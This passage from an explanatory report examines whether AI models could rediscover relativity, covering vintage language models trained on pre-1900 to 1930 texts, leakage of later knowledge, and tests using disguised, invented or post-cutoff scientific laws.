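Later knowledge could get in at several of these stages. In another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla writes that the standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data". He also trained a cleaner model, with five passes over filtered physics texts, but version 6 appears to be built on the standard one. The fine-tuning data are a second possible source of later knowledge. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that these data consist of answers that modern language models wrote freely.

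Grading is a less obvious way for modern knowledge to reach the model. If the grader only marks each answer good or bad, each mark conveys at most one bit of information, so a few thousand marks could convey a few thousand bits. A sentence stating that light comes in packets whose energy depends on frequency contains perhaps a hundred. The grader cannot supply that sentence directly, because it can only reward what the model happens to write. But if the model writes something close, a grader that knows modern physics can guide it the rest of the way, which is help Einstein did not have.

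Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. Hla took version 6 from step 385 of the reinforcement learning, where its score peaked. Scores fluctuate during training, so choosing the peak probably makes the model look slightly better than it is.

### The puzzles and the answers

Hla's prompts covered blackbody radiation (the glow of hot bodies), the photoelectric effect, special relativity and general relativity. In them, Hla described the relevant observations, listed the assumptions of classical physics and asked which one was wrong.

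Giving the model a list of possible answers is a large hint, since making the list is much of the work. It also makes guessing easy. A model that picks at random from five items will be right about one time in five, and a hopeful experimenter may remember only the correct answers.

Philip Ball covered the project in a 2026 feature for Nature. According to 张, whose article draws on Nature's reporting, GPT-1900 once answered the photoelectric puzzle by proposing that light breaks up into many independent pulses. The answer resembles Einstein's light quanta, but the model may simply have applied George Stokes's description of X-rays to ordinary light. In 1896 and 1897, Stokes, a British physicist, had proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and English journals of the time discussed the idea. Einstein's proposal also had a quantitative part, the energy hν,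 which a pulse in the ether lacks.

Hla's own account includes an answer describing light as definite quantities of energy, which is closer to the idea. It also includes one describing gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent, but that is less impressive because Hla's prompt had supplied the elevator thought experiment.

Hla concluded that the model was mostly repeating plausible words. 张 similarly reported that it could produce reasonable-sounding physics without understanding how the phenomena were related, and that its better moments led to no further progress. Independent test scores support this. Luo and colleagues gave several historical models the ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions, most with four options. The base version of GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, about the score expected from random guessing.

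A smaller experiment shows how easily a weak model can produce an isolated correct sentence. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a 110-million-parameter model that learned only from texts in which the Earth stands still. The model occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it stated the geocentric view in only 3.3% of its outputs, so it had hardly learned the theory it was supposed to overturn. After further training on geocentric astronomy, it produced both kinds of statement less often. The paper does not treat the stray sentences as reasoning towards Copernicus's theory, and suggests that the model was too small to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. The same is probably true of GPT-1900's remarks about light.

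Hla also trained a sister model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. It would therefore have an easier task than a model with Hassabis's 1901 cutoff, especially if the training text includes Lorentz's 1904 paper, which appeared in English.

### talkie, a larger model from 1930

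Talkie-1930 is the largest vintage model that its makers have described in detail (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English printed before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

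They also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and the same amount of training compute, on web pages. This is the best control in any of these projects, because the two models differ mainly in their training text. On average, talkie did worse, particularly on tests of knowledge, but about half of the gap disappeared once the team removed questions that made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Old text seems to be only a moderate handicap for models of this size.

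Luo and colleagues found something similar with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. On scenes that did not depend on modern life, talkie got 51.2% right and Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, got 66.2%. When they had the scenes rewritten in older prose, talkie got 52.3% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0%, so much of the original gap came from the style of the questions. Still, the near tie is not a strong result for talkie, which has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

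*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, ranked talkie's base version first in every category when it scored the probabilities that models assign to possible answers. But when models had to answer questions of historical knowledge, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The model appears to have learned its period's writing style much better than its knowledge.

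### Can it go beyond its texts?

Levine and colleagues also tested talkie and a series of smaller vintage models on programming in Python, which dates from 1991. Each prompt contained a few example programs followed by a new problem, and the model had 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, and every correct answer they gave was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

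In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. talkie had to write the function that decodes it, and it copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But talkie had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character, so luck is also a serious possibility. The slow but steady rise in the success rate as the models grew is better evidence. Such models can evidently do a little with material unlike their training data, but reversing a cipher is far simpler than developing a new theory of time.

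A model with a 1930 cutoff cannot take either version of Hassabis's test, because its training text includes both theories of relativity. It could be tested on later ideas, and Levine and colleagues mention Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography (the process behind photocopiers) and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

Turing's paper is the best match for the Einstein test. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a mechanical method could decide every statement of a certain kind of logic. To answer them, Turing first had to define exactly what a mechanical method is, which he did by describing an imaginary machine. Like special relativity, this was a short conceptual step on a problem already in print. Turing's answer was no, and Alonzo Church reached the same answer independently in 1936. Mathematicians could also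 check a model's proof. The examiner would have to translate the question, since Hilbert and Ackermann wrote in German and talkie was trained mainly on English.

Before using talkie for this, the examiner would need to find out how much it knows about computers. Levine and colleagues asked it who was president in 1936 and which laws he signed. A model whose knowledge ended in 1930 might conceivably guess Franklin Roosevelt, who had just been re-elected governor of New York, but it could hardly guess the names of his laws. Yet talkie named three of them, though it gave 1935 as the date for two that Congress had passed in 1933. It also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Because talkie can get details such as dates wrong, an examiner who asks only for exact facts could miss some of the later knowledge that leaked into it.

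talkie's later training brought in modern influence as well. The team first took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's replies, and its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier version came out of this stage writing "listicles", the list-based articles common on modern websites. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as the judges in future.

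In April 2026 the developers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, were training a larger model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and hoped to release it that summer. In September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and its developers do not appear to have released the larger model by early December.

### Models with a 1913 cutoff

Two other projects have a cutoff close to Hassabis's 1911. Luo and colleagues, at universities in Canada, Britain and Australia, built TypewriterLM from English texts published between 1700 and 1913. They name the Einstein test as one use for a model without leakage but do not attempt it. Economic historians at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

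| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Which theory of relativity it could be asked to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | Special, then general |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | 40 billion tokens | Special, then general |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | General |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | General, with the 1913 version |
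| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Neither |

General relativity would be somewhat easier to rediscover with a 1913 cutoff than with a 1911 cutoff, because Einstein and Grossmann published their first version of the theory in 1913. But that paper was in German, so an English archive would probably not contain it.

TypewriterLM is most useful for showing how to post-train a model with less contamination from modern text. Luo and colleagues required every answer in the training examples to use only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them. The team then used these examples to train the historical model to write questions, which produced 287,860 question-answer pairs. In a comparison on 376 prompts, the model trained on the smaller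 set won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which had learned from unrestricted modern answers. So avoiding modern answers seems to weaken general conversation only slightly. Nobody has shown that the same approach can teach a model to reason about physics.

Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on school science. It answered 27.9% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 35.6% for talkie and 51.6% for Qwen3-4B. TypewriterLM did only slightly better than guessing, so a serious attempt at general relativity would be pointless.

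### Measuring leakage

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how surprising a model finds later events. For a description of an event, the measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A model's surprise at a text is low when it assigns the text a high probability. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times. The average increased for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern for several historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while a modern model's surprise stayed nearly flat. These results show that the cutoffs are broadly real, but an average over hundreds of events would barely change if a model had learned about three or four of them from misfiled books.

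Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information beyond what was in the question. The first two columns of results below use this looser standard, which does not require the right year. The last column is the second result divided by the first.

| Conversational model | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff | Ratio |
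|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| talkie-1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

GPT-1900 has the lowest raw leakage figure, but it also failed to recall most of the events from before its cutoff. The ratio roughly corrects for this. If the models recalled leaked events as easily as legitimate ones, their training texts would have covered between 1.5% and 3% of the later events. That estimate is probably too low, since a leaked event is likely to appear in fewer documents. The counts are also small (about nine later events for talkie and two or three for GPT-1900), so a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference between models.

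Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalog dates. For a journal, the catalog may give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a 1913 filter if the journal is old enough.

An archive that files every volume of a journal under the first year of its series could ruin an Einstein test. Annalen der Physik, which published Einstein's 1905 papers, began in the eighteenth century, as did the British Philosophical Magazine. Such an archive would date special relativity before 1800. Physics journals hardly mention presidents and wars, so questions about those might not reveal the error. An examiner would do better to check the date of every scientific journal volume and then question the model about minor physics results from after the cutoff.

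Searching the text for later dates helps but produces false alarms. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes two from a Polish archive that ends in 1918: a comic story from 1905 set in 1953, and an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989. Searching for "relativity" would also produce false alarms, since Victorian philosophers wrote at length about the relativity of knowledge.

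### How much physics survives in the texts

Even if an archive is perfectly dated, a model may learn physics poorly from it if the text is badly transcribed. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into text that a language model can use. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old books. For the same amount of computing, training on conventional OCR text achieved only 30% of what training on human transcriptions did. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors, but the team found that it sometimes inserted modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of training only on old texts.

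Equations probably survive scanning and cleaning less well than ordinary prose. OCR software designed for lines of words tends to garble fractions and superscripts, and the cleaning may then delete them. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters. Kocur removed long lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, and those lines contained about half of all the digits in the archive. Both rules help produce readable prose, but they would also remove many displayed equations and tables of measurements. A model trained on such an archive could read about Maxwell's equations without ever seeing a legible copy of them.

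Most of these archives are also in English. The physics that came closest to special relativity was mostly in German and French, including Lorentz's 1895 book, Voigt's paper on coordinates and Poincaré's essays on time. A model trained on English texts would have Maxwell, FitzGerald, Michelson and Morley, and Larmor's papers. With GPT-1900's cutoff, it would not have Larmor's 1900 book, *Aether and Matter*, which collected much of his work.

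Scientific writing is a small part of what remains. Harvard's library books, which cover every subject, supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text. The separate collection of Royal Society papers supplies 70 million tokens, or 0.13%, and physics is only one of the sciences it covers. Hla's extra training on physics texts is a reasonable response, but it cannot add literature that nobody has scanned properly.

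### The arithmetic of scale

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much data their best models learn from, but Thinking Machines Lab published the figure for Inkling, an open model it released in July 2026. Inkling learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. That is about 2,000 times as much data as GPT-1900 learned from and 170 times as much as talkie did.

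Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, was trained on 28,035 books. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives their total length as 2.93 billion tokens, or about 105,000 per book. At that length, Inkling's training data would fill about 430 million books. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, from all periods and in all languages.

A common rule for choosing the size of a model comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which Kocur uses to plan his Polish models. For a fixed amount of computing, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per parameter. Applied to the English archives, the rule gives these sizes:

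| Training text | Tokens | Share of Inkling's total | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 22 billion | 1/2,000 | 1.1 billion parameters |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 1/830 | 2.7 billion |
| talkie-1930 | 260 billion | 1/170 | 13 billion |
| Estimated English text before 1931 | 1 trillion | 1/45 | 50 billion |

talkie follows the rule exactly. GPT-1900 had about a third of the text that its size calls for. TypewriterLM made up the difference by going over its archive about two and a half times, which brought it to 19 tokens per parameter.

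The trillion tokens in the last row are a preliminary estimate by Levine and colleagues, who think they could collect well over that amount. They expect it to be enough to train a model comparable to GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. An archive that stopped in 1901 would be smaller. If it contained half a trillion tokens, which is probably generous, the rule would suggest a model of 25 billion parameters.

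Developers can train models larger than these on the same text, with diminishing returns, or go over the text several times. Developers of modern models often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the shortage of old text look worse. Inkling, for example, has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on about 46 tokens per parameter, or 1,100 per active parameter.

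The difference in computing is larger still. A usual approximation is

arithmetic operations in training ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

This gives about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-1900's pretraining, 2 × 10²² for talkie and 1.1 × 10²⁵ for Inkling. Inkling used about 25,000 times as much computing as GPT-1900. With more money, developers could train larger vintage models and close that part of the gap, but the supply of nineteenth-century books is fixed.

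### How much the failures count

OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, on millions of web pages, some of which must have explained relativity. It answered 28.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, more than GPT-1900 did. Even so, nobody would expect GPT-2 XL to give a coherent derivation of relativity. People should therefore have expected GPT-1900 to fail whether or not they think language models could discover relativity, and its failure gives them little reason to change their minds.

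The vintage experiments give slightly better evidence about specific explanations for why models fail. Comparing talkie with its modern twin suggests that old language is not the main obstacle, at least for basic skills. talkie's small successes with Python are weak evidence against the view that such models can only repeat what they have read. Neither result bears directly on Zahavy's argument about new axioms, because reversing a cipher doesn't require one.

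A much larger vintage model might succeed, but no one has yet trained one large enough to find out. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks an AI scientist would need to combine existing human knowledge with real-world data and an ability to work with mathematical objects. If he is right, training on more old texts would not be enough.

Researchers could learn more from the next failure by giving the same puzzles to a modern model of the same size, trained on texts that include relativity. If the modern model cannot explain the answers either, the models are too small for the test. Researchers could also check first whether the vintage model can solve ordinary physics problems from its period. A model that cannot calculate the fringe shift Michelson and Morley expected has no real chance of explaining why they did not find it.

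Reinforcement learning could help with this, too. Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning has come from using it on problems whose answers a computer can check. Cambridge University printed difficult examination problems in mathematics and physics throughout the nineteenth century. Algebra software could check a vintage model's answers to many of them, and unlike the modern grader Hla used, it would contain no physics from after 1900.

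## Experiments with modern models on disguised or simulated discoveries

Vintage models have too little text to train on, but a simulator can supply unlimited data about planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on simulated orbits and found that it had not learned Newton's law of gravity. Modern language models have already been trained on text about Newton and Einstein, so researchers who test them have to disguise the answer, suppress it or choose one that cannot have been in the training data.

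### A model that learned only orbits

The orbital study comes from Harvard and MIT, and Sendhil Mullainathan is one of its four authors. It appeared in July 2025, the same year as the conference that accepted it, although 张 dates it to July 2026.

The team simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide. They then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match.

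Next, the team tested whether the model could apply what it had learned to a related task. They gave it the correct gravitational force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system and trained it further to predict the rest. Newton's law makes the force depend only on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

A model that kept track of those quantities should have needed few examples to predict forces, but this model's predictions were badly wrong. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the team looked for the law behind the predictions using symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and none was Newton's law. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities,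 the search found the correct law all five times, so the task was possible.

The model probably had no consistent law of gravity, and the search fitted these five formulas to whatever pattern it found in each sample. If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's, as the paper's notation suggests, the first formula hardly varies, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

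### Why the orbital model missed the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the model's design. A network that receives positions as tokens starts with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001 and has to learn this from the data. The original model had learned it only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances, let alone forces.

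Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added small random errors to the training data, so that the model learned to recover from its own prediction errors. In this simplified setting, the new model predicted orbits well. But when it received 100 past positions, its internal activity matched the geometry of the ellipse much better than it matched the force. The force could be read clearly from that activity (R² of about 0.999) only when they limited the model to the last two positions.

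The reason is that over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where a is its acceleration. Two points are too few to trace an ellipse, so the model has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines.

This shows that the failure is not inherent in the type of network, but a machine might still not find Newton's law unaided. Liu and colleagues chose two positions knowing that Newton's equation needs exactly two, and they looked for force inside the network because they knew it mattered. They acknowledge that the model never states a law. The version that learned ellipses also predicted better over long stretches, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it over the version that learned force.

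### What this says about large language models

The orbital study is good evidence that accurate prediction does not automatically produce a general law. It is much weaker evidence about whether a large language model could find one, because a language model can propose a formula, write a program to test it and try again. The orbital model had no words or equations, and nobody asked it for a theory.

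Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the planet as orbiting the sun but did not identify the extra numbers as forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the other 440 positions were poor.

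The models could have done this without discovering anything, by recognizing the inverse-square law and calculating the remaining forces. In the paper's example prompt, multiplying each of the first two forces by the square of its distance gives about 0.0212. The test therefore shows that these models failed to recognize a known law in an unlabeled column of numbers, at least when they had to write out hundreds of answers as text. Later models do much better on related tasks when they can run experiments or write code.

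### Planetary data in disguise

Panchekha disguised the subject more thoroughly. He simulated two planets orbiting a star for 30 years, with orbits similar to those of Earth and Mars, and calculated where the star and the outer planet would appear in the inner planet's sky. He gave about 15,000 observations to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service, and told it they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a simple, almost geometrical explanation. He wanted to see whether it would find that the planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler announced in 1609.

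ChatGPT Pro worked for 67 minutes. It tried a moving triangle, then circles, then circles added to those circles, much as ancient astronomers had done. It also considered a combination of two circles, equivalent to both planets circling the star, but it never reached ellipses. When Panchekha told it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking and concluded that the data supported that answer.

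Panchekha's data were precise enough to distinguish an orbit like that of Mars from a circle, even though such an orbit's short axis is only about 0.4% shorter than its long one. Kepler gave up his best circular model because it missed some observations by 8 arcminutes, or 0.13 degrees. Panchekha rounded his angles to a thousandth of a degree, so a similar error would have been more than a hundred times the rounding.

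The disguise also removed information that Kepler had. He knew he was looking at planets from a moving Earth, while ChatGPT Pro had to work out that the columns were angles on a sphere. Panchekha admits that this may have made the task too hard. He reports a single attempt and does not give the model's exact version. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model. His result shows how a strong model can get stuck, but it is weak evidence about what models can do now.

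### Known ideas without their names

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues presented *AInstein*, a proposed experiment closer to the Einstein test, at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. They would rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to rebuild the solutions. The fuller study that Mishra and colleagues released under the same name uses recent machine learning papers instead.

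A language model reduced the abstracts of 1,214 papers from the 2025 ICLR conference to problem statements that left out the solutions. Another model then proposed a solution to each problem, and AI critics sent it back for revision until they accepted it. Of the three models tested, OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B did best. An AI judge rated about 74% of its proposals as feasible and complete, but only 19% as matching what the researchers had done. With a different AI judge, the figures were 84% and 18%. The other two models, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, did considerably worse.

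The study interprets the gap between the two figures as a sign that the models solve problems instead of recalling solutions. That is plausible but not certain, because nobody carried out the proposals, and an idea that looks feasible may not work. The models may also have seen some of the papers, since researchers often post their work online before a conference. In a separate comparison using 2026 papers, which the models could not have read, 20 researchers judged proposals without knowing who had written them. Excluding ties, they rated the models' proposals better at solving the problem 73.5% of the time.

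The failures are more relevant to Einstein's case. In one example, both models proposed moving a known type of memory network into curved space, as the published paper did. Another paper had sped up AI agents by borrowing a trick from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is clear whether they will be needed. For that problem, the models proposed only conventional improvements. Einstein's move from gravity to the geometry of curved surfaces was a much longer jump between fields. The study did not include the leading closed models of its time or any models released since.

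### Making a model forget

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is easy but, as Yakura and colleagues warned, unreliable. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes a prompt telling a model that its memory ends on the last day of a chosen year, but the model can follow it only by recognizing which of its knowledge dates from after that day.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reinvent well-known computer science algorithms. They first suppressed the models' knowledge of the algorithms through unlearning, which is further training that weakens a model's recall of a subject. The models failed to reinvent nearly half of the algorithms. The ones they did reinvent tended to have a simple structure or a simple central idea.

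Because unlearning may leave traces of the answer behind, the study treats its success rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. The true limit may be higher, since unlearning an algorithm could also damage skills that a model would need to reinvent it. In a second finding, preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, made it much less likely to produce the algorithm. This supports the study's main conclusion, because a model that was reasoning its way to the answer should not have needed the name.

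### Discoveries from after the cutoff

An examiner can avoid most of these problems by choosing a discovery that is newer than the model. For example, a model whose training data end in early 2026 can try to find something that researchers published that summer. The model keeps all its ability and knowledge of earlier science, and nobody has to train a new one. But few discoveries from a period of months or a few years are likely to be as important as relativity, and each one becomes useless as a test once developers train newer models on it.

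*InquiTree* (2026) compared how AI agents handled research problems from papers published before and after the models' training cutoffs. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. Memory probably explains part of the difference, but the test drew on only 30 papers, and the later ones may have been harder.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, measured the help from memory more directly. They took 20 classical laws and 24 recent relations, mostly from physics, whose papers had appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026. Nine models had to predict the results of simulated experiments, with or without measurements to work from. The score was

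score = 1/(1 + average error)

where an error of 1 is the largest the team would tolerate. Without any measurements, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.64 on the classical laws and 0.32 on the recent ones. When it could choose its own experiments, it scored 0.998 on the recent laws, which means that its average error was about 1/500 of the limit.

Finding the exact formula was much harder. Given four measurements, GPT-6 Astra recovered 67% of the classical laws but only 21% of the recent ones. Zhao and colleagues report that strong models tend to fit polynomials, sums of powers that can approximate almost any smooth curve over a limited range. Polynomials can predict well without explaining the results, much like the extra circles in ChatGPT Pro's answer to Panchekha.

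### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

The best-known test on an unpublished finding involved Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that together propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Google announced it in February 2025, when it ran on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the co-scientist a question that his team had already answered in unpublished work.

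Penadés's team studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like particles. They make their own protein shells but need the tail of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. A given tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in different species. The team had found that cf-PICIs can take tails from many different phages. After two days, the co-scientist returned five hypotheses and ranked this one first. The team had worked on the subject for about a decade, but that included experiments to confirm the idea, which the co-scientist did not do.

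The dispute is about how much of the answer the system already had. In 2023 the team published a paper whose title says that these elements spread by stealing phage tails, and New Scientist reported that the co-scientist was given this paper as background. Penadés replied that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

Both points seem fair. A reader who knows that cf-PICIs take tails, and that tails determine which bacteria they can enter, could easily guess that they use several kinds of tail. The co-scientist still had to choose this explanation over others and rank it first. Like Le Verrier's abduction, this one left the existing theory in place. It is also a single case that Google publicized, so it does not show how often the system fails on similar questions.

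### Invented laws

A law that researchers make up cannot have appeared in a model's training data. A common method is to alter a real law, for example by making gravity weaken with r¹·⁵ instead of r², and have the model run experiments in a simulated world where the altered law holds. This also tests whether the model relies on its measurements when they contradict the physics in its training data.

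Zhao and colleagues made an altered version of each of their laws. Given four measurements chosen in advance, none of the nine models recovered the exact formula of any altered classical law. On altered versions of the recent laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 10% of the time, or 17% when it chose its own experiments. Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing familiar laws makes unfamiliar ones harder to learn. But they altered the classical and recent laws in different ways, which could account for some of the difference in results. Many formulas also fit four measurements, and a human physicist might well choose the familiar one too.

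The same study shows how much a list of possible answers helps. When GPT-6 Astra received both the real and the altered formula, it correctly identified which one applied in more than 95% of cases after a single experiment. Hla's prompts to GPT-1900 gave similar help by listing the assumptions that might be wrong.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from six sciences. They added new terms to published formulas and realistic noise to the simulated measurements. They also checked which published formulas each model could recall before seeing any data. Eleven of the formulas were known to every model, and 46 were known to none.

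| Formulas in the memory check | Average success at finding the published part | Average success at finding the whole altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all 14 models | 92% | 12–13% |
| Known to none | 61% | 12–13% |

Memory helped the models find the published part of a law but made almost no difference to whether they found the whole law. GPT-6 did far better than average, finding the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall. This is reasonably strong evidence that it can infer new mathematical structure from data. The figure is higher than in Zhao and colleagues' test partly because the tasks differ and partly because Huang and colleagues accepted the right structure without requiring an exact match.

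In a related test on real data, Huang and colleagues found that models often generated better formulas than the ones they submitted. This supports Shalyt and colleagues' view that choosing between ideas is a large part of the difficulty. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 than for GPT-5.4-mini, so it may be closing.

All these tests tell the model which quantities matter. Einstein had to change what one of those quantities meant, and his equations for moving clocks were the same as Lorentz's, so a grader could not have distinguished their theories even by checking for the exact formula. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), in which an agent studies particles that obey a hidden force law, also asks for an explanation in words, which would at least let a grader check the interpretation. A test closer to Einstein's problem would include a false assumption in the description of the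 simulated world and check whether the model abandoned it. The assumption would have to be one that no physicist has ever abandoned, because otherwise the model could get a hint from the history of physics.

### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the main designs from 1 (best) on how well they guard against memorized answers and how closely the task resembles Einstein's. The ranking is a judgment based on how researchers have carried out the designs so far.

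| Design | Protection from memory | Closeness to Einstein | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on simulated orbits | 1 | 7 | It has read nothing, but nobody asks it for a theory |
| Invented laws | 2 | 5 (tie) | The full answer is new, but the variables are given |
| Laws published after the cutoff | 3 | 5 (tie) | Stated cutoffs may be wrong, and the variables are given |
| Unpublished finding (co-scientist) | 4 | 1 | Earlier papers held much of the answer, but the task was to explain a puzzling fact |
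| Research problems without their solutions (AInstein) | 5 | 3 | Some papers may have leaked, but the answer is an idea |
| Disguised planetary data | 6 | 4 | The model knows Kepler's laws, and the task is to find a pattern in data |
| Unlearned algorithms | 7 | 2 | Traces may remain, but the model has to rebuild a basic idea |

The tests that best prevent models from relying on memorized answers are mostly the least like Einstein's work. An examiner can easily invent a formula that nobody has seen, but a scientific puzzle that requires a new concept is much harder to invent. Unpublished findings are the best compromise, especially if the examiner chooses many of them in advance and reports every failure.

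## What AI's discoveries of 2026 show about the test

AI's discoveries provide evidence about the Einstein test without a historical cutoff, because answers that nobody knew could not have been in the training data. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But people had already posed all of those problems, and no AI has yet proposed a new physical principle that physicists accept.

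### The Erdős conjecture

On 20 May, the day Hassabis said that today's systems "clearly can't" pass, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine points give eight such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

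Erdős improved on the simple grid by looking at longer distances within it. In a large grid with whole-number coordinates, each point has four neighbors at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those longer distances into unit distances, which gives about eight pairs per point instead of two. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like

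n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Each point (a, b) of Erdős's grid can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems, which form grids in many dimensions and have far more steps of length 1. It then projected the grids onto the plane, preserving those lengths. Known theorems of algebraic number theory guarantee that suitable number systems exist. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain appears only for enormous numbers of points, but it disproves the conjecture.

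OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions and asked the model whether he was right. The model, which OpenAI had not built specifically for mathematics, chose the approach and wrote the proof without further help. Outside mathematicians then checked and simplified the proof.

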